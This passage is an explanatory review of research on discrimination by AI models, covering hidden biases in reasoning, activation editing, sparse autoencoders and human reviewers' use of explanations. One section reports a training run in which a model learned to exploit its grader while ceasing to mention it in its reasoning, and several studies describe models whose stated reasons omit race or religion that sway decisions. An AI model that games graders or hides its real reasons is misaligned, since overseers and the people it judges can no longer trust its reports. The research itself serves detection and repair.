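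Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to others to decide whether a shift, such as a preference for flawless English, is unfair. Proficiency in English isn't a protected trait, but people born abroad may make more mistakes, so a lender that penalises mistakes may have to justify the rule against a claim of indirect discrimination.

Fluency in Spanish may be a proxy for ethnicity. To find out whether models favored language skills in general, the researchers repeated the hiring test with French, German and Mandarin, using 200 résumés for each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models tested. French and German had little consistent effect, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests Spanish matters partly because it signals ethnicity. The evidence is thin, though, because none of these effects passed the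 strict version of the test, and QwQ-32B, the model with the original bias, wasn't among the four.

### When the reasoning does mention the factor

Such factors do sometimes appear in a model's stated reasoning. In the loan task, religious affiliation appeared too often in the other six models' reasoning to count as hidden.

It is harder to say how common such openness is. For six of the models, the researchers classified every factor that didn't turn out to be a hidden bias. They had dropped 47% of these factors because the reasoning routinely cited them and 36% because it cited them when decisions flipped, while 17% had no significant effect. The paper adds the first two figures and applies the total, 83%, to the cells without a hidden bias in its results tables. But the total covers every factor that entered the search, and the printed tables mark 91 cells as not significant or not tested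 and only 40 as cited. The researchers also never tested whether the factors in the 47% influenced decisions. Many of these were things like seniority and technical experience, which a recruiter would be expected to discuss. So the 83% doesn't measure how often models disclose discrimination.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open model. For one factor in the admissions task, its reasoning cited race in 67.5% of unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It described one student as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favour. The search found no hidden biases for Grok in admissions, but this doesn't mean that Grok treated applicants equally, because the search stops testing a factor once the reasoning cites it often enough.

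The researchers' definition of a citation can also miss hidden biases, because it counts dismissing a factor as citing it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which counts as citing it. A model could therefore write that religion is irrelevant, favour one religion anyway, and not have that bias listed as hidden.

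The exact limit of 30% matters little, because the reasoning usually cites a factor either in most cases or in almost none. Moving the limit to 20% or 40% would change how only about one factor in twenty is treated. The judge model is a larger source of error. It agreed with two human readers in 84 of 100 cases, and it more often marked a citation where they found none than the reverse. When the researchers instructed a model to follow 40 secret biases, the search found 34. It missed the other six because the judge marked them as mentioned in the reasoning.

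Looking for small hidden biases can also distract from larger effects that appear in a model's stated reasons. In hiring, flawless English raised one model's interview rate by 21.5 points, over three times the effect of the largest hidden bias. Because it was mentioned in the reasoning in 79% of responses, the search for hidden biases filtered it out. Someone who wants to repair the model should probably start with the effect of flawless English.

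Training a model to reason at length may not make its reasoning more faithful. James Chua and Owain Evans reported in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed the influence of planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, found no such difference between QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and an ordinary model built on the same base. In the loan task, each had three hidden biases, and each model's reasoning cited 97% of the factors that had a significant effect. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one task. A planted hint is obvious in the prompt, whereas an association between a name and creditworthiness comes from training, which may be why the association is less likely to appear in the model's stated reasoning.

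### Warning signs in the reasoning

Reasoning that isn't faithful can still contain warning signs. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of reasoning that tend to precede biased answers, whether or not the wording is prejudiced. They used 31,372 questions about pairs of people from different groups. Many don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". They counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched a stereotype.

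A judge model labelled six kinds of behaviour in the reasoning of two Qwen3 models. Overthinking (second-guessing repeatedly or returning to the same options more than three times) best predicted a biased answer, and longer reasoning alone didn't account for this. Openly attributing a trait to a group without support didn't significantly predict bias overall, but it did when the question lacked the information needed to answer it. Ramineni and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rajwal and colleagues (2025), which also found that biased statements in the reasoning don't strongly predict biased answers.

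Only 0.72% of the Qwen3 models' answers were biased. When overthinking occurred together with either an unsupported assumption or outside claims about a group, the share rose to as much as 30%, though most of those answers were still unbiased. Overthinking may not cause the bias, since a confusing question could lead to both overthinking and a stereotyped guess. Ramineni and colleagues claim only an association and don't assume that the reasoning is faithful.

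An association between warning signs in a model's reasoning and biased answers is enough for some purposes, such as filtering out suspect answers. The researchers had models answer each question eight times, discarded attempts whose reasoning showed the warning signs, and took a majority vote among the rest. For Llama 3 8B, this cut biased answers from 12.4% to 7.4% compared with a vote among all eight, and accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. But a rejected applicant would gain little from learning that the reasoning contained too much second-guessing, because that doesn't identify which trait, if any, affected the decision.

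Telling a model to watch for bias made stereotyped answers rarer, but it also raised the error rate of one of the Qwen3 models from 11% to 29% on questions that contained the answer. Most of the errors were needless replies of "unknown".

### Training a model not to mention it

Penalising prejudiced reasoning during training can go wrong, though a developer who finds it may be tempted to do so. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means exploiting the grader to earn a high mark instead of doing the task.

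*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from a training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

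The experiment was about cheating on tasks, not race or sex, but the mechanism would be much the same. Suppose the invented lender penalises its language model whenever the reasoning mentions an applicant's neighbourhood. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring neighbourhoods or by using them without mentioning them. Either way, an auditor who reads the reasoning will find less to object to. The lender would do better to penalise the model when changing only the neighbourhood changes its decision.

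### Testing the decisions without an explanation

A paired-input test doesn't require the model to state its reasons. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, 120 real résumés and changed only the names or pronouns. In separate runs, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Yet five of the seven models offered women less money, by an average of under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries. An investigator who asked only about hiring would have missed the lower pay.

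The researchers also asked the models to give reasons, to try to reduce bias. This didn't work reliably, but it made the models less likely to hire anyone. Compared with the basic instructions, hiring fell by 15% in the tests with gendered names and by 26% in the tests with pronouns. So if a company's model normally answers without reasoning, an auditor who turns reasoning on to see how it decides is examining different decisions.

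A paired-input test provides evidence that a particular change in the text affects a model's decisions, even if the model is secret and its reasoning is misleading or absent. But a person or another model has to think of the change to test, and a model that passes every test on names could still reject most of group B because of how its members describe their work.

Randomness makes the test harder to use in an individual case. One resubmission was enough for the invented lender's original formula, but with a language model the investigator has to submit each version many times. Suppose the model approves an application in 70 of 100 runs when the applicant is Hindu and in 45 when the applicant is Christian. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so a rejected Christian applicant has good evidence that religion lowered their odds of approval. But the model also rejected the Hindu version 30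 times, so this applicant might have been rejected anyway.

The test also doesn't show how a sentence about religion changed the model's assessment of someone's debts. A developer who wants to remove the effect for every wording, including untested ones, has to find where the model represents the trait. Karvonen and Marks, and Ahsan and Wallace, have looked for this representation in the models' activations.

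## Looking for protected traits inside generative models

A language model carries out billions of calculations on an application before it writes the first word of its response. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the intermediate results of these calculations, look for those that vary with applicants' race or sex, and change them to see whether the decision changes. Those who rent a model over the internet usually can't do this, so researchers mostly experiment on models that anyone can download.

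### Directions, steering and ablation

The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, explains that each token has a long list of activations, and that every layer of the network uses the list to compute results and adds them to it. A single number often varies with several unrelated concepts, so it means little by itself. A concept such as gender more often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, along which many of the numbers change together.

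Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters, and that at some layer the model has only two activations per letter. They average (5, 5) for group A and (1, 2) for group B. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction from group B to group A, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). To find a letter's position along this direction, we multiply its first activation by 0.8 and its second by 0.6, and add the results. The average position is 7 for group A and 2 for group B. A letter with activations (7, 4) is at position 8, which is closer to group A's average, so we would guess that its writer belongs to group A.

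We can also change the letter's position and let the model continue from there:

| Intervention | Position | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | (7, 4) |
| Steering 5 units towards group B | 3 | (3, 1) |
| Ablation, which sets the position to zero | 0 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Shifting to the midpoint between the groups | 4.5 | (4.2, 1.9) |

In this example, zero lies beyond group B's average, in a region where the model may have seen few real letters, so it is not a neutral position. If we instead shift every letter to 4.5, both groups have average activations of (3, 3.5).

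As with race in chest x-rays, finding a trait in the activations shows proxy capacity, not proxy use. A model that writes letters to applicants must represent their sex to choose between "Mr" and "Ms", whether or not sex affects who gets a loan. Suppose the lender's decision depends on −3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second. Our applicant then scores −5 both before and after the shift to the midpoint, and both groups average 5, so the decision doesn't depend on group membership even though the activations reveal it. If the decision depended on the first activation alone, the same shift would lower the applicant's score from 7 to 4.2.

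Ablation tests whether the model's answers to ordinary inputs depend on a direction. Steering shows what effects the direction can have, but these may go beyond its normal effects, because strong steering can produce activations that no real letter would. Either intervention can also change more than the trait, because the direction may partly represent something else that differs between the groups, as with hair length in TCAV.

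### Hiring with realistic details

Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to stop it from favouring candidates by race or sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked in more realistic hiring conditions. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

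With little other context, the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates were about 2 percentage points or less in the four downloadable models. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they only had to answer yes or no. Asking them for a sentence or two of reasoning first made the gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gaps were about 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15.

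All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the gaps for sex were smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting them made little difference. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced the same pattern.

In another test, the researchers removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The two groups of colleges are in the same two cities and have broadly comparable standing. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, so removing names may not be enough to hide race from a model.

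Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex in the models' reasoning, including for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. The model accepted it from "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that the skills were transferable, and rejected it from "Todd Baker" partly on the grounds that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

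### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

To remove these gaps, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations. They found the directions for race and sex using a separate set of short, artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. For each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and calculated

u = (m₁ − m₂) / s, scaled to a length of 1

where m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' averages and s is the standard deviation of each activation. Dividing by s keeps the few activations that vary widely in any text from dominating the direction. The midpoint is

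b = (m₁·u + m₂·u) / 2

where the dot stands for the calculation of a position, as in the two-number example. While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces every activation list v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This moves v to the midpoint along u and does not change the part of v at right angles to u. The method does this for both race and sex, at every token and in every layer, without retraining the model. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the positions to zero, but the Gemma 3 models then stopped giving valid answers.

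The edit reduced the gaps in all four downloadable models, typically to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from invented scenarios. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, had only halved the bias in two smaller models and generalized poorly to prompts with a different layout.

The models lost some general ability, which the researchers measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted in the realistic setting:

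| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That is plausible for Mistral, but not for Gemma 3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the level of the higher one adds only 6 points to the average, and closing separate gaps of that size for race and sex would add at most about 12. The edit therefore seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

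The edit also shrank the gaps between colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college signals prestige, region and academic focus as well as race, and they consider this result their best evidence that the models were responding to race. It is good evidence but not conclusive. The method, as they describe it, removes race and sex together, and Morehouse is a men's college, so some of the effect could come from sex. The race direction could also include other differences between the groups in the artificial scenarios.

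For a company that runs its own model, this is still the most promising fix of its kind. But it only makes the model treat otherwise identical candidates alike. The model could still mark candidates down for gaps in employment, which may be more common among women. The experiments also covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes.

### Finding concepts without naming them first

Karvonen and Marks had to choose a trait and supply labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that sorts a model's activations into concepts without anyone choosing them in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that it rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of units, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that aren't. One common version trains the network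 to minimise

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one and the zᵢ are the latents. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents. Because the network can use only a few at a time, each tends to specialise in one concept. To label a latent, researchers collect the texts in which it is most active and have a language model describe what they share.

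In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used this method to look for race in medical text. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and existing sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. The standard labels were sometimes very inaccurate for medical text. A latent labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was often active on heart valve replacements, and one about highways was active on "bypass". So they had a language model write new labels based on clinical notes.

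They next trained a simple classifier to predict from the latents whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. In both models, the most useful latent was one for references to African Americans. By itself, it scored 63 in the smaller model and 72 in the larger one, on the scale where guessing scores 50.

The latent was most active in passages that included the words "Black" or "African American", or mentioned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the passages also included mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Those can apply to patients of any race, so the latent represents a cluster of associations and not just race. Ahsan and Wallace found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI.

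### Making a patient "more Black"

Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the latent to test whether it affects what the models write. They gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models also had to state the patient's race, so the researchers could check whether the steering had worked.

| Latent strengthened | Model | Answers stating that race | Change in "yes" answers, in points |
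|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gemma 2 2B | 100% | +51 |
| Black | Gemma 2 9B | 78% | +80 |
| White | Gemma 2 2B | 80% | −1 |
| White | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | +9 |

The models' explanations never gave race as a reason. In one case, before steering, the smaller model wrote that the note didn't mention race and that nothing suggested a risk. After steering, it described the patient as African American, answered yes, and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

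The difference between the Black and white latents is striking, but the figures exaggerate the effect race would have in ordinary use. The researchers chose the steering strength by testing a range of values on 100 other cases, looking for many "yes" answers without too much damage to the text. The results are therefore closer to the latent's maximum effect than to its normal one. Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race, but the latent is also active on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may have introduced violence directly. The experiment shows that the models link these ideas with Black patients, but not how often that link changes an assessment without steering.

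### From invented patients to hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by removing the latent. They first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, 500 for each, and counted how many were Black. They compared ablation with an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

| Condition | Model | Black patients originally | With the instruction | With the latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
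| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction in all three cases, although the study set no target for what the shares should be.

The next tests were closer to clinical work. For the same three conditions, the models had to judge from a real patient's notes whether the patient was at risk. A further 100 scenarios described people in pain who all needed medication, and asked whether they should get it. The researchers wrote either "African-American" or "white" into each case and compared the models' preference for "yes" over "no". They reported the differences as logarithms, which convert into odds:

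| Task | Model | Odds of "yes" for a Black patient relative to a white one | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 1.16 | No change |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 2B | 1.19 | No change |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | No change |

The smaller model was more willing to give Black patients pain medication and the larger one was less willing. Removing the latent for Black identity together with the other latents about race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, had almost no effect. Removing them in five layers at once didn't help either. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of the five tests, but in the cocaine test it pushed the model too far in the other direction.

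Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is easy to isolate when a model generates a fictional patient, but spread out and mixed with medical concepts when it processes real notes. If so, removing race could also remove information the model needs to assess the patient. Their result looks like the opposite of Karvonen and Marks's, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to sparse autoencoders alone. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer, took their directions from labelled groups and tested hiring decisions. Neither study tried the other's method on its own task.

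### Bias that moves around

Some researchers look for the parts of a network that produce biased output, rather than for the trait itself. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied the connections between components in three old models, GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. They gave the models openings such as "Afghan people are so" and measured how likely the next word was to be positive. They estimated how much a connection mattered by calculating what would happen if it carried the activations from a different sentence, such as "Emirati people are so", while the rest of the model processed the original. They did the same for professions and words associated with men or women.

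They conclude that bias is highly localised, because most of the important connections were in a minority of layers. This seems overstated. In Llama 2, the layers were 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, fourteen in total. To cut their measure of bias by 90%, they also had to disable up to 40% of the top-ranked connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large.

The important connections were also unstable. Those for nationality had little in common with those for gender, and adding "As expected" to the start of a sentence about nationality changed most of them. Further training on Shakespeare changed them too, even though it left the bias as it was. An auditor who has found the responsible parts of a model would therefore have to look again whenever the developer retrains it, even for an unrelated purpose.

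Disrupting these connections sometimes damaged other abilities. For one type of sentence about nationality, GPT-2 Small became 36% less biased but performed 23% worse at judging grammar and 20% worse at recognising names. Llama 2 became 35% less biased on another type of sentence, with almost no loss of other abilities. In GPT-2 Large, one attempt increased the bias by 9%.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked more directly whether stereotypes can go while knowledge of demographics stays. They had Gemma 2 9B assign a race or sex to 400 names, where the trait is relevant, and to 41 professions, where it isn't. The aim was to remove latents so that the model would spread professions more evenly across groups and still recognise the names. They measured unevenness as

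Σ P × log(P / R)

where P is the share of answers that name a group, R is that group's share if all were equal, and the sum covers all the groups.

They compared choosing latents by their estimated effect on the answer with choosing them by how closely their activity follows the presence of a group. Removing the latents with the largest effects on guessing sex from names reduced unevenness by 6%, and recognition of names improved slightly. The same approach for race reduced unevenness by 34% and recognition by 2%. The answer to their question is therefore a partial yes, but the reduction for sex is tiny. A model that had assigned 90% of engineers to one sex would still assign about 89%. With four races, a 34% reduction would lower a 90% share to about 78%.

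Removing only the latents that ranked highly by both methods, however, could nearly double the unevenness for race. When the model had to match professions with levels of education, removing the latents with the largest effects made it answer "bachelor's degree" almost every time. Choosing latents by correlation worked better for this task. Even the successful edit for race increased stereotypes about janitors and carpenters, though it reduced them for engineers and sheriffs.

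The latents with the largest effects were mostly active on formal phrases, technical terms and academic language, not on words for race or sex. This may help explain why Ahsan and Wallace had so little success with real notes. They removed latents whose labels mentioned race or ethnicity, but the model may have relied on others whose labels looked harmless.

### Image models

Bias in an image generator shows up in who appears in the pictures, rather than in a decision as it does when a language model screens candidates. If a generator draws a man nine times out of ten when someone asks for a doctor, deleting sex from its activations wouldn't solve this, because it still has to draw somebody. Developers would need to change how often it draws women, which they could measure by counting, as Ahsan and Wallace did with invented patients.

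Peng and colleagues cite work by Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja, who used sparse autoencoders to make diffusion models, a common type of image generator, forget chosen concepts. More detailed evidence on protected traits comes from image search. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a search can match them. They wanted searches for something unrelated to sex, such as a hair colour, to return men and women in the same proportions as the whole collection.

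The usual method is to train a classifier to find the latents that reveal sex, set them to zero and rebuild the picture's list of numbers from the rest. On a collection of celebrity photos, this made the results more skewed, raising a measure like Shan and Mueller's from 0.11 to 0.26, though with wide variation. Bărbălau and colleagues instead combined the latents into a single direction and removed that from the original list, which lowered the measure to 0.08. This changes the original list in only one direction, whereas rebuilding it from latents also introduces the sparse autoencoder's errors.

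With different latents, the usual method reduced the skew to 0.06 but nearly destroyed the model's ability to classify hair colour. The model's score for the worst-served group fell from 75 to 53, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The researchers' own method kept that score at 75. They think the method would also suit image generators, but they didn't test it on one.

### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

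These mixed results are part of a wider dispute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents help to detect concepts in a model's activations, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods, then chose again with latent-based classifiers added to the options. Under normal conditions, the latent-based classifiers did best on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance, because the method that looks best on one sample isn't always best on the next. They gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and often did worse when the test cases differed from the training cases.

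Peng and colleagues reply that such tests start from a known concept, while sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. They point out that latents can't contain more information than the activations they come from, so a classifier that uses the activations directly has an advantage. But someone must first choose the concept for that classifier to detect. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidate concepts, and researchers can then check any of them without the latents. For fairness research, Peng and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to find which features of an application affect a model's decisions, beyond the demographic ones researchers usually test.

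This distinction fits the medical study well. Race was a known concept, and a plain instruction usually reduced its effect more than ablation did. The discovery was that one latent covered both Black identity and cocaine. A doctor could follow this up by editing the notes and running the model again.

The reply doesn't answer everything in the critique, though. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using latents to find misleading correlations and faulty labels in datasets, which is a kind of discovery, and simpler methods gave similar results. A language model can also propose unknown factors, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' search for hidden biases. Peng and colleagues cite their own comparison, in which sparse autoencoders found better explanations than a language model did for things like the popularity of news headlines, but that comparison didn't concern discrimination.

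In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks looked for latents about race or sex that affected a model's answers in simple tests, where it appeared unbiased. Models with more of these latents seemed to show larger gaps when the tests included realistic details. If that finding holds up, it would help a company decide which model to buy. But they tested only a few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, and the analysis didn't reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail.

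Some of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning towards more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

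Both teams still see value in looking inside models. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. If the trend continues, auditors will learn less from what a model writes about an applicant and will depend more on these methods.

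## What reviewers and courts can do with an explanation

An explanation helps against discrimination only if somebody acts on it. A loan officer might overrule the model, a rejected applicant might sue, or a judge might order the lender to change its rule. Each of them first has to recognise that something is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, but mostly with members of the public recruited online rather than with loan officers or judges.

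### When the explanation names race

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 American crowdworkers to judge a model that predicted reoffending from the Broward County records and took race as an input. Participants read descriptions of six defendants. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and then rated the fairness of the model's prediction from 1 to 7. Depending on the participant, the explanation gave the weight of each feature, statistics about past defendants, the outcomes of similar defendants, or a list of changes that would have reversed the prediction. About half of the participants judged a second version of the model, trained on altered data so that race had almost no weight.

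Participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, and gave lower ratings when a change of race would have reversed the prediction. Explanations about the individual defendant made those cases stand out more than general descriptions of the model did. The most effective explanation told participants that the defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. But it lowered ratings only among those who already thought using race was unfair. The other third thought it was fair or had no firm view. This difference became statistically clear only after the researchers added participants' opinions to the analysis, so it is less certain than the other findings.

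The experiment also made discrimination easier to find than it would be in practice. Changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants, but the researchers chose the cases so that two of the six each participant saw were of this kind. A reviewer working through the whole set would see one such case in about every 44. The model also used race as a feature, which few commercial models do.

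### A women's college instead of gender

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a proxy replaces the protected trait. Their 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The loans were real, but the researchers assigned the applicants' genders so that women were less likely to repay. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and the model marked down women's colleges. All the colleges had similar rankings, so a reviewer had no obvious reason to prefer one.

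Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. Nobody had told them to look for unfairness. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, this is what the chart changed:

| | Gender shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.89 points | No clear change |
| Approvals of women | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
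| Approvals of men | No clear change | No clear change |

The first row supports the common suspicion that people object to "gender" on a list but miss a proxy for it. The second row is more worrying, because the chart made decisions worse for women in both cases. People who could see that the model penalised women still followed it more closely than people who couldn't. In the college version, some participants accepted the model's penalty and wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college.

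Accuracy rose by 4 points with gender and 2 points with college, but this follows from the study's design. The researchers measured accuracy against outcomes in which women repaid less often, so anyone who moved towards the biased model became more accurate by that measure.

After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that American regulators use as a warning sign. Some of those in the college version also learned which colleges were mostly female. Among people who had both the chart and this information about colleges, approvals of women rose by 10 points in the next ten cases. Their decisions were then no fairer than those of people who had received neither the chart nor the warning, so the warning had roughly undone the harm from the chart. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice,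 since no group did the second round without a warning. The warning did not persuade one participant, who said that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### The same recommendations with different reasons

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid a bonus for each right answer. The researchers trained two models that gave the same recommendation for all 14, so only the explanations varied. One model used words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "she" and "husband". A third of the participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw one model's important words highlighted.

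Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six followed the stereotype by labeling a female professor as a teacher or a male teacher as a professor.

| | No explanation | Job words highlighted | Gendered words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

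The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, that people who saw gendered words thought the model less fair and rejected its advice 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job words. But they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, so the explanations hadn't made them better at telling the two apart. The gap between women and men shrank because participants mistook fewer female professors, and more male professors, for teachers. Half of the stereotyped recommendations were wrong, so a participant who rejected more of them would narrow the gap without getting better at the task.

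Highlighting words about the job had the opposite effect. It reassured people about a model that made exactly the same stereotyped errors, and the gap widened. A firm could therefore make its model look fair without changing the recommendations, by choosing a version whose reasons sound relevant. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that highlighting features is not a reliable way to make decisions fairer.

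### Showing the groups instead of the reasons

Newer experiments show people how a model treats whole groups. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers. The dashboard compares how often the system suggests a vacancy to each group and estimates how many suggestions would change if, for instance, a woman were a man. The researchers gave it to 35 human resources workers and 35 jobseekers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who took longer did better.

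They did this without understanding much of what they saw. The median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards, and how well people thought they understood it was a poor predictor of their score. The task may have been fairly easy, since the front page displays the three groups with the worst results. Even so, a display that shows people the comparison seems more useful for finding a gap than a list of features from which they have to infer one.

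Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether such information changes decisions. Forty-eight people without legal training decided on parole for invented prisoners, whose reoffending rates were equal across race and sex. They worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less bias by race and sex than when they worked alone, but only a little less than with the recommendations alone, which the researchers had balanced across groups. The experiment suggests that people respond to a warning, but it can't show whether a real system's warnings would be right, because the researchers generated the amounts of bias at random instead of measuring a real model.

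People also have to read the explanations they are shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not always read them in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

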